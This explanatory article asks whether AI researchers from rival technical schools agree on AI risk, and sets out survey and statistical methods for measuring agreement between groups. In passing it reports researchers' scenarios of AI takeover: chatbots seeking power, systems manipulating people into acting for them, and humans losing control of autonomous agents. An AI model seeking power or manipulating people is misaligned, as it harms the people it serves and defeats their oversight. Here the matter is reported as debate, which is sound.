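# Whether AI researchers from rival technical schools agree on AI risk, and how their agreement is measured

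## The rival schools of AI and what they could agree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, but they have never agreed on how to do it. Since the 1950s, the best-known dispute has been between those who write a machine's knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules and those who train networks of simple, neuron-like units on examples. Researchers who share a view of how to build intelligence form a school. Members of several schools have also spoken publicly about AI risk, a term that covers harms from misinformation to human extinction. Outsiders may be inclined to take the warning more seriously if people who disagree about almost everything technical really do agree that AI is dangerous.

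In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google and began to talk openly about the technology's dangers. Within days Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, responded in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. Marcus wrote that he loves symbols and Hinton hates them. He also disagreed with Hinton's view that neural networks "understand" the world, and thought Hinton probably expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability) sooner than he did. But he wrote that both men were "really, deeply worried about AI" and seemed to be moving towards a common idea of what to do about it.

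Marcus announced this agreement himself, basing Hinton's side of it on an interview in the *New York Times*. He then sent his thoughts to Hinton and published the reply with his own comments in *AI risks, short-term and long*, where he judged that they still differed on technical details but both saw serious risk. How much they share depends on what those technical details are and on what "agree" means.

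### One task, three schools

The symbolic school builds AI from explicit symbols, rules and logic. The connectionist school builds it from neural networks that learn from data, and its present form is deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the dispute, traces the difference to two views of thinking. The symbolic school sees thinking as calculation with symbols that carry meaning, while the connectionist school sees it as emerging from many simple operations that run in parallel and mean nothing individually. Hybrid (or neuro-symbolic) researchers combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

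A small task shows the difference. A machine receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must report whether they differ. A symbolic programmer solves this with one line: IF the inputs are different THEN answer yes, otherwise no. Anyone can read the rule and check it against the four possible cases.

Connectionists have solved the same task by training a simulated network instead of giving it a rule. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT who did much to shape the symbolic school, described their experiment in *One AI or Many?* (1988). In each training cycle, the network received one of the four pairs, produced an answer and got a signal indicating whether the answer was right. The training procedure then adjusted the strengths of the connections between the network's units. The network needed 2,232 cycles to learn the task. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or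 that it learned so slowly.

The hybrid approach makes little sense for a task this easy, but it would make more sense if the two digits were handwritten. Nobody has a good list of rules for recognising every way people write a 0, but neural networks handle this well. In 1989 Yann LeCun, then at AT&T Bell Labs, trained one to recognise the handwritten digits of American postal codes. A hybrid designer would use such a network to turn each image into a symbol, then compare the symbols with the one-line rule. A strict connectionist would train a single network on pairs of images and have it learn the comparison as well.

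Marcus favours hybrids, despite his remark about loving symbols. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), he argued for combining deep learning with symbolic AI and cited Google search as proof that this can work. Google search uses a store of symbolic knowledge to help decide whether "Paris" means the city in France, the one in Texas or Paris Hilton, and a neural network to find synonyms. Marcus's opponent, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, rejected hybrids. Lange thought they disagreed about whether engineers give a system its intelligence or the system learns it. The 2023 exchange was therefore between a hybrid researcher and a connectionist, whose views are closer than those of a purely symbolic researcher and a connectionist.

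Other camps include probabilistic researchers, who represent knowledge as degrees of belief. If smudged handwriting leaves a 90% chance that the first digit is a 1 and a 20% chance that the second is, and the two are independent, then the chance that they differ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Researchers in reinforcement learning let a system act and reward it for good results. DeepMind used this method to train a program to play the Atari game Breakout. Marcus often pointed out that when another firm, Vicarious, moved the paddle a few pixels, the trained player played badly. Embodied AI starts from the idea that intelligence depends on a body acting in its surroundings. It drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit rules could not capture what people do. These camps overlap. DeepMind's game player was also a neural network, so its builders belonged to two of them.

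### The Perceptrons dispute and what came after

The rivalry is old and fairly bitter, and much of it has been about money. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the Perceptron between 1957 and 1961 with US Navy funding. Its hardware version connected 400 photoelectric cells to artificial neurons, and electric motors changed the connection strengths as the machine learned. In 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what the simplest networks can and cannot do.

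One-layer networks cannot do the two-digit task. Such a network multiplies the two inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results and outputs yes if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*. For the pair 0, 0 the sum is 0 and the output must be no, so *t* is at least 0. For 1, 0 and 0, 1 the output must be yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the network also outputs yes for 1, 1, which is wrong. Adding a second layer makes the task possible, but researchers at the time lacked a good general way to train one.

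Many people took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Olazaran argues that this became the official reading because the symbolic school was then gaining institutions, resources and authority, although the evidence left considerable room for interpretation. His doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), dates the closing of the controversy to the late 1960s and its reopening to the late 1980s. Papert's account partly supports this argument. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to annoyance that funds were going to what he considered misleading applications, but he protested that more than half of the book reported things that perceptrons can do.

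According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA gave out between 1964 and 1974. Who held the funds partly explains why most of the field agreed for about two decades that neural networks were a dead end. Funding may also influence what AI researchers agree about on other questions.

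The symbolic school had its commercial peak in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, an early one, used 600 IF-THEN rules to diagnose infectious blood diseases. The programs turned out to be very complex and limited in performance, and their market collapsed. Connectionists had meanwhile found a training method, backpropagation, which they brought to wide notice in 1986. It works backwards from the error in a network's output to correct the connections in its lower layers. But from about 1995 to 2007, conferences refused the connectionists' papers, and most of the machine-learning community preferred a rival statistical technique, the support-vector machine. In 2012 Hinton's team entered an image-recognition contest. A computer-vision researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues that the team's error rate was about 17%, compared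 with about 27% for the other leading entries. Deep learning then took over in one field after another.

Today's best-known systems are neural networks at the core, with a good deal of conventional software around them. Developers connect language models to search engines, databases and programming tools, and a model may write a program that an ordinary computer then runs step by step. Someone like Marcus can call this a hybrid, because explicit symbols do the part of the work that must be exact. A connectionist can reply that the network learned when to use the tool, without an engineer writing the rule. The two approaches have probably mixed more in the systems than among the researchers. Cardon and colleagues took 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and mapped which of the 100 most-cited authors appear together in reference lists. The map split into two communities,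 with Minsky in one and Hinton and LeCun in the other. Their data end in early 2018, before the spread of large language models.

### How a technical view could bear on a view of risk

None of this is about danger yet. A researcher can get from a belief about machines to a belief about harm in at least four ways, and they do not all lead to the same conclusion.

The most obvious disagreement is about timing. Anyone who thinks larger neural networks will keep improving has reason to expect powerful AI soon, while anyone who thinks they lack an essential part has reason to expect it later, because somebody must first find that part. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* covers an interview in which Hinton said he used to think smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. A Brookings commentary argues that the threat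 to humanity is not pressing because AI firms are not very close to building a system that could pose it, though they must face it eventually. Such judgements quickly become outdated, and they matter only for harms that require a very capable machine, which fraud does not.

Another route concerns goals. In a symbolic program, the designer writes the goal into the code. The designer of a neural network chooses a measure of success and a body of data, and any aims the finished system has come from training. Someone who credits networks with real understanding can easily suppose that they might acquire aims nobody intended. Hinton told the BBC of a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power, as Fortune (2023) reported. Someone who sees only imitation in their output would find this harder to believe. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus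 called much of what these systems do "a kind of unreliable mimicry" and objected to Hinton's view that they have experiences in the same sense as people. These views do not settle the question of risk, since a hand-written goal can be badly written, and a system with no aims of its own can serve the aims of a criminal.

The schools also differ in how easily people can inspect and control their systems. A person can read MYCIN's rules one at a time and change the bad ones. What a neural network has learned lies in millions or billions of connection strengths, none of which means much by itself, and Cardon and colleagues say that connectionists knowingly gave up intelligibility for performance. This difference gives symbolic and hybrid researchers a reason to worry more about control, but Hinton, a connectionist, worries about it too. He doubts that a less intelligent thing can control a more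 intelligent one and, as Fortune (2023) reported, knows of no examples. His doubt would apply equally to a superhuman symbolic machine. The fate of expert systems also suggests that legible rules are no longer much help once there are enough of them.

The last route is competence, where opposite technical beliefs can both lead to alarm. Hinton fears that machines will be too capable. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports him saying that systems that have read everything Machiavelli wrote will know how to manipulate people, and could get them to pull levers the systems cannot pull themselves. Marcus worries about what he called "Mediocre AI" in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, from late March 2023, meaning unreliable software that is widely used and has access to other programs and to the world. He argues that the danger depends on power, which often amounts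 to access, rather than on intelligence, since a person of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who calls AGI a convenient fiction, worries in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* about a society that hands so much of its thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence.

A researcher's school is a poor guide to how much he or she worries about AI. Marcus agrees with LeCun, a connectionist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that large language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Yet in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* he criticises LeCun for playing down the risks. Marcus and Hinton share the worry but reject each other's account of the machines. Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer, the network design behind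 ChatGPT, runs an AI company in which Hinton has invested. He told O'Brien that talk of an extinction-level event was unproductive and even harmful to practical policy. These examples show that any combination of technical view and level of worry is possible, but three or four prominent men cannot establish how the schools at large think.

### Four things that people may agree on

Saying that two researchers agree about AI risk can mean that both think concern is warranted, that they have the same harm in mind, that they consider it about equally likely, or that they want the same thing done about it. They may agree in one of these ways and disagree in another.

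Marcus and Hinton agree that concern is warranted, but that is the easiest kind of agreement to reach. O'Brien found that the founders of modern AI all warned of dangers but disagreed about what those dangers are. Margaret Mitchell, who once led an AI ethics team at Google, complained to him that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech that hurt people now to worry about something further off.

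Marcus and Hinton partly agree about the harms AI could cause. Marcus quoted Hinton's worries, from a newspaper interview, about misinformation, deliberate misuse and the difficulty of controlling machines that learn unexpected behaviour, and wrote that he agreed with every word. He added that he had made each point independently in a talk less than two weeks before, although he had heard of Hinton's concerns in March and publicised them himself. They disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Marcus wrote in March that Hinton's scenarios seemed to centre on rapidly self-improving computers, which he did not see as an immediate possibility. In his own worst case, terrorists and propagandists use language models in ways that lead to a nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen, killing many people,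 though perhaps not everyone.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio distinguishes the use of AGI by companies and governments to dominate others from accidents in which everyone loses control of it. He notes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could refrain from the dangerous experiments and would no longer absolutely need to solve the technical problem of control. Two people who both say "AI is dangerous" may therefore want different remedies, one a treaty and the other a research programme.

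There is hardly any agreement on how likely catastrophe is. Marcus had posted a thought experiment that assumed a 1% chance of catastrophe, then explained that the figure was only hypothetical and that nobody has any idea how likely these outcomes are, except that the chance is not zero. He endorsed Hinton's remark from March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, a phrase that fits a chance of one in ten as well as one in ten thousand. By early May, Fortune (2023) reported, Hinton had gone further and placed himself among those who think the risk is existential and close enough to need a great deal of work immediately. In June, however, Marcus told AFP that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, at least for the time being, because the scenarios were not concrete (Hürriyet Daily News, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

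Both wanted leading scientists to work together on controlling the technology. Marcus proposed a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI backed by governments and large companies, and he thought that Hinton had independently come to "a very similar place". He was reading rather a lot into Hinton's hope that scientists would collaborate. Marcus signed the one concrete proposal of that spring, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Hinton did not, and he told CNN (2023) that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. Even so, Hinton had said in the *New York Times* interview that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. At a conference that MIT Sloan reported on, he allowed that stopping might be the rational course, but he thought it naive to expect competing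 companies and countries to do it.

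## How agreement between groups of experts is measured

Marcus found out how far he agreed with Hinton by writing to him, but that method doesn't work for two whole schools. Measuring agreement between schools means sampling AI researchers, assigning each of them to a school, asking them questions and reducing their answers to one or two figures. A careless choice at any of these steps can make two schools look as if they agree when they do not.

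### Who counts as an AI researcher

Most surveys select AI researchers by their publications. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a narrower criterion and contacted the 2,652 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2018.

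Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They included anyone with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. By their count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 responded. An explicit rule like this at least lets readers see what share of the population answered, here only about 5%.

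A rule that selects experts by publication misses engineers who build systems without writing papers and anyone who has retired. If symbolic researchers are older on average, as the history of the field suggests, the rule probably removes more of them than of connectionists. For one of their groups in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) chose the 100 most-cited AI authors of all time who were still alive, a criterion that didn't exclude retired researchers. They questioned their other groups in 2012 and 2013, drawing them from a conference on the philosophy of AI, a pair of conferences on AGI and a Greek professional association. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their single response in each, which makes the groups look slightly more alike than they are.

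Other surveys rely on respondents' own accounts of their expertise. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) recruited through mailing lists and kept anyone who identified as an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences, which left samples of 98 and 86 people. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) accepted either a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one published paper. Most of Field's AI safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their answers may reflect that programme as much as the profession.

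The choice of conferences matters when a survey compares schools. Zhang and colleagues sampled from NeurIPS and ICML, which specialise in machine learning and may yield too few symbolic researchers to compare with other schools. Grace and colleagues also included AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly. They reported that the NeurIPS and ICML authors answered much like the full sample, although the full sample included those authors.

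### Sorting researchers into schools

The easiest way to assign people to schools is to ask them, but the labels in existing surveys mostly describe employers or research topics. Field asked respondents what they were working on and offered academic research, industry and AI safety as answers. Michael and colleagues let people tick every subfield that fitted their recent work, and 26% ticked machine translation and multilinguality, which doesn't identify a school because a translation system can be built from rules or from a neural network. A direct question about schools would still produce errors, because some labels are more prestigious than others and people's work changes. Someone who trained in logic and now adapts language models could honestly pick either school.

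Classifying researchers by publication venue covers people who never answer surveys, but it is too coarse to separate the schools at general conferences, where they publish side by side. The participants who allowed Grace and colleagues to name them include both Bengio and Ronald Brachman, who is known for his work in symbolic knowledge representation. At specialised conferences, the method errs in one direction by counting a hybrid researcher who presents the neural half of a system at NeurIPS as a connectionist.

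The map that Cardon and colleagues drew from reference lists groups authors who are discussed together, but those authors do not always agree. It places Dreyfus, a critic of symbolic AI, in the symbolic community with Minsky, along with two other critics, the philosopher John Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. It places Vladimir Vapnik with Hinton and LeCun, although he co-invented the support-vector machine, which once competed with their neural networks. The map also covers only famous authors, some of them long dead.

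Cardon and colleagues also used keywords, but to sort publications rather than people. Terms such as "expert system", "Prolog" and "tree search" put a paper in the symbolic corpus, while terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" put it in the connectionist one. A paper could fall into both if it described DeepMind's Go program, which combined deep neural networks with tree search, or if it was a logician's attack on deep learning.

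Questions about how to build intelligence come closest to what defines a school, but they are hard to write. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machines and allowed more than one choice. Of the respondents, 39.6% chose neural networks and 21.3% chose logic-based systems. The percentages for all the options add up to about 474, so the average respondent chose nearly five approaches, and such answers do not divide people neatly into schools.

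The wording of a belief question can also greatly change how many researchers are counted in each school. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, so connectionists were a small minority if that belief defines them. But 51% agreed that strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary for some important problems. If connectionists are defined as those who reject that statement, they were nearly half. Sorting researchers by reputation would not have settled the matter, because respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the statement on scaling, when 17% did.

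Field's nearest equivalent is the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", where ML means machine learning. It would classify Marcus correctly but might well misclassify LeCun, a connectionist who shares Marcus's doubts about large language models. A good questionnaire would therefore ask separately whether respondents are connectionists and whether they have confidence in today's methods. It would also let researchers who favor hybrid approaches say so instead of making them choose a side.

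The questions that assign people to schools must leave out risk. Field grouped beliefs by how strongly they went together and found two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The first outlook includes the belief that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. That suits Field's purpose, which was to map opinion, but treating these outlooks as schools and then comparing their views of risk would be circular.

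### What to ask, and on what scale

Surveys need separate questions to measure agreement on whether concern is warranted, which harms to expect, how likely they are and what to do about them. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and they point out that a high answer can mean the scenario is especially likely, especially disastrous or both. Two schools could therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely a scenario is and how bad it would be.

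Differing definitions cause similar problems. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues used the same term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much stricter standard. Comparing one school's answers under the first definition with another's under the second would not show whether the schools agree. Even small changes in wording can alter answers considerably, so both schools need to see the same question in the same format.

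Answers to a yes-or-no question depend on where the question sets its threshold. Michael and colleagues asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that they would have agreed with a milder statement, but they were counted with people who see no danger. The survey offered four answers from "agree" to "disagree", with no midpoint, to push people to decide where they stood. Because this pushes undecided people to one side or the other, two schools that are both mostly undecided could look firmly opposed or firmly united.

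Probabilities allow finer distinctions if the form accepts small enough steps. Müller and Bostrom had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe, in steps of 1%. On such a scale, a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand and another who thinks it is one in a million will probably both enter 0% and appear to agree exactly.

Researchers can also be asked whether they think they agree. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much". This question measures what researchers believe about each other's views, and Michael and colleagues found in their survey that such beliefs were badly wrong on several points.

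### Percentages, medians and shares of variance

The simplest summary is the percentage of respondents who agree, but this depends on which responses are counted. Michael and colleagues left out responses from people who called a question ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to answer, and these made up more than a tenth of responses on some questions.

Two schools can have equal percentages even when their individual members often disagree. Suppose 60% of each school calls AI a serious danger and the rest do not. If one person is picked at random from each school, the chance that both say yes is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that both say no is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The two therefore agree 52% of the time, only slightly more often than two coin tosses would match.

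For probabilities and dates, most researchers report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, and it covers the middle half of the group. A few extreme answers hardly affect either figure, but they can move the mean (the ordinary average) a long way. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They left "never" answers out of both figures. For the year of 90% probability, this excluded 28 of 170 people.

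A third statistic, the share of variance lying between groups, addresses the schools directly. Call each person's answer *x*, the mean of that person's school *m* and the mean of everybody *M*. Then

share between schools = sum of (*m* − *M*)² ÷ sum of (*x* − *M*)²

with both sums running over every person. The result is 0 if the schools have the same mean and 1 if everyone in a school gives the same answer but the schools differ.

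Suppose that five members of school A and five of school B state the probability, in per cent, that AI will cause human extinction. A's members answer 1, 1, 5, 20 and 50, and B's answer 1, 2, 5, 15 and 40. Both medians are 5. The means are 15.4 and 12.6, and the overall mean is 14, so each school's mean lies 1.4 from it. The top of the fraction is 10 × 1.4², or 19.6, and the bottom is the sum of the squared distances of the ten answers from 14, or 2,822. The result is about 0.7%, so knowing a person's school is almost no help in guessing their answer.

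These schools agree with each other, although their members have large disagreements that are unrelated to school. One member of A puts the probability of extinction at 50%, while two others put it at 1%. Two members of A differ by 23.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.3 points for a member of A and a member of B.

If A's members answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and B's answer 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50, the means are 2 and 34, each 16 away from the overall mean of 18. The numerator of the fraction is 10 × 16², or 2,560, and the denominator is 3,086, so about 83% of the variance lies between the schools.

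| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| School A's answers (%) | 1, 1, 5, 20, 50 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| School B's answers (%) | 1, 2, 5, 15, 40 | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50 |
| Median of A; median of B | 5; 5 | 2; 30 |
| Median of all ten | 5 | 12 |
| Share of variance between schools | 0.7% | 83% |
| Average gap between two members of A | 23.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Average gap between two members of B | 18.2 points | 14 points |
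| Average gap between a member of A and a member of B | 17.3 points | 32 points |

A survey that ignored schools and reported one median for all ten people would give 12% in the second case. Nobody gave that answer, which is the midpoint between the closest answers from the two camps, 4% and 20%. A reader who saw only the median could not tell that the camps exist. The interquartile range, from 2% to 30%, would show that the answers vary widely but not that they differ by school.

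The pooled median also depends on how many people from each school answer. If A has ten times as many respondents, with the same mix of opinions, the pooled median falls to 2, and if B does, it rises to 30. Group size probably also lowered the pooled median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. For the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance, the medians of the four groups were 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050, yet the pooled median was 2040. The group with the 2040 median supplied 72 of the 170 responses.

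Errors in sorting people into schools make a real difference between them look smaller. If the measurer in the second case mistakenly puts the person who answered 4 in school B and the person who answered 20 in school A, the share of variance between the schools drops from 83% to about 53%. With enough such mistakes, two opposed schools would appear to agree. How strongly a low share supports agreement therefore depends on how accurately people were sorted.

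The share also depends on the scale. Answers of 0.001% and 1% are nearly the same in percentage points, though the second is a thousand times the first. A researcher who cares about such ratios can take logarithms of the answers first, but must then decide how to handle answers of zero, which have no logarithm.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who each worry about nearly everything will agree on most questions whether or not they share a view of any particular danger. Statisticians use Cohen's kappa to correct for this when two people judge the same list of items:

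kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each says yes. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a connectionist and a symbolic researcher each review ten possible harms from AI, and each calls eight of them serious. They both say yes to seven harms and both say no to one, so they agree on 80% of the list. Because each says yes so often, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

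Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of people and to numerical answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For probabilities, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference between two people's answers. Alpha can also be calculated when answers are missing, which is useful for surveys like that of Grace and colleagues, where each person gets only a random selection of the questions.

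Both measures need several items. If researchers answer only one question, such as how likely extinction is, the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are calculated from the same answers, so alpha is 0 however close those answers are. Both measures also describe agreement among individuals. To compare schools, an analyst could calculate kappa for every pair of researchers from the same school and every pair from rival schools, then compare the two averages. If the averages are about the same, school makes little difference to agreement, even if agreement is poor overall.

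### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Researchers often compare two groups with a significance test, which measures how surprising the data would be if the groups did not differ. If the data would not be very surprising, the test has failed to find a difference. That can happen because there is none, or because the sample was too small to detect one. For example, a survey of two people per school would almost never find a significant difference on any question.

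In the first case with schools A and B, the means differ by 2.8 points, which is nowhere near significant. But with only five people on each side, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the schools at large runs from about −19 to +25 points, so school A might be far more worried than school B, or far less. The equal medians describe these ten people well but are weak evidence about the rest of either school.

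An equivalence test treats the groups as different unless the data show that they are close. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points. The test must then rule out a difference of that size or larger in each direction separately. In practice, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. Schools A and B fail by a wide margin. If the means and the spread of opinion stayed the same, the schools would need roughly 390 respondents each to pass. This estimate is rough because the answers are so lopsided. Passing would show only that the averages are close, and individuals could still be as far apart as before.

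Grace and colleagues once put two wordings of a question about AI safety research to different respondents and merged the answers because they found no significant difference. That decision holds up, since the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations and 1,329 people had answered. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 90% interval reaches roughly 0.12 standard deviations at most, so the two wordings would also have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

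Müller and Bostrom reported no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents favoured and their predictions, but did not give its size or a confidence interval. With 170 responses, a significance test would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time.

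## What leading researchers of each school have said and signed

Most people encounter the question of whether AI researchers agree through a few famous researchers, whose interviews and signed statements reach many more people than any survey. The table gives the positions of nine of them, each with a dated statement on risk. Mitchell's statement is several years old, and the others date from 2025 or 2026.

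| Researcher | School | View of present systems | Main worry | Dated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Connectionist | They understand, and may soon be smarter than people | People losing control of them | November 2026: humanity might have been better off without AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Connectionist | Increasingly able to act alone, and poorly guarded | Autonomous agents, manipulation of people | November 2026: "We're racing towards huge dangers" |
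| Yann LeCun | Connectionist, but rejects language models as a path to human-level AI | Very limited outside mathematics and software | Large firms shaping regulation against newcomers | October 2026: AI takeover is science fiction |
| Andrew Ng | Connectionist | Useful but uneven, and short of the context people have | Exaggerated fears that lead to laws against open models | August 2026: disputes the story of AI as a new species that could take over |
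| Gary Marcus | Hybrid | Unreliable, and not superintelligent | Present harms, and power concentrated in a few AI companies | September 2026: AI will not kill all humans by 2030 |
| Stuart Russell | None neatly (rational agents, probability) | Their makers cannot control more intelligent successors | A race between companies and between nations | 2025: the race leads "towards the edge of a cliff" |
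| Melanie Mitchell | None neatly (analogy and abstraction) | They lack humanlike understanding | People trusting them too much | June 2023: AI is not an existential threat |
| Rodney Brooks | Embodied | Overhyped, especially for physical work | Hype, and robots that injure people | September 2025: keep well away from full-size walking robots |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Language models imitate people and do not learn from experience | Conflict with machines that people try to enslave | September 2025: succession by digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable |

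Several of the nine are hard to assign to one school. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, works on reasoning with probabilities and on rational agents, which are systems that choose the action they expect to turn out best. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, built a program that solved analogies between strings of letters by combining explicit concepts with many small competing processes. Sutton's reinforcement learning systems often contain neural networks. LeCun is plainly a connectionist, but on 16 September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

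Nobody in the table is a purely symbolic researcher. The founders who would have represented the symbolic school, such as Minsky and John McCarthy, are dead. The table therefore supports only a comparison between connectionists and a mixed group of other people.

### Connectionists who disagree with each other

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Despite this shared technical background, they disagree sharply about the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

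On 9 September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in the next ten years, above 10%. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. It also opens by saying that he considers more than 10% reasonable, but that was Derbyshire's wording.

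In October Hinton told the Guardian that he gives a figure to show that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious. He compared it to hearing that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, which is enough to stop someone from getting on. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) also includes a complaint from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% over the coming decades has no basis in science. Hinton would apparently accept part of that, since he does not claim to have calculated anything. But he is still making an estimate when he calls 1% foolish, even if a loose one.

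Hinton's figures have also changed. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of a book that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him in 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%. The sequence of 50%, then 10% to 20%, then 10% is not evidence of a falling trend, because the figures cover different periods and questions. His estimate of how soon the danger will come has shortened more steadily, from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to "perhaps 10 years, perhaps less", as he told the BBC in remarks published in Spanish in Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). In his November interview with the Guardian, he denied being a doomer and still thought AI could bring a wonderful future. He also feared mass unemployment and a society torn apart by inequality, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey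 Hinton*.

Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more of an optimist. His main stated concern then was that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation, as Fortune reported. In September 2026 he told AFP, in an interview carried by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that agents acting on their own were the central threat. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme", but said that shutting down a banking system would already be very serious. His emphasis had changed, but the more extreme worry was not new, since he had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20% in 2023. He sounded no calmer by November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers,"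 AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported LeCun's view on 1 October. Eleven days later, he gave his reasons at an event in Seoul. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, except in mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports his claim that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

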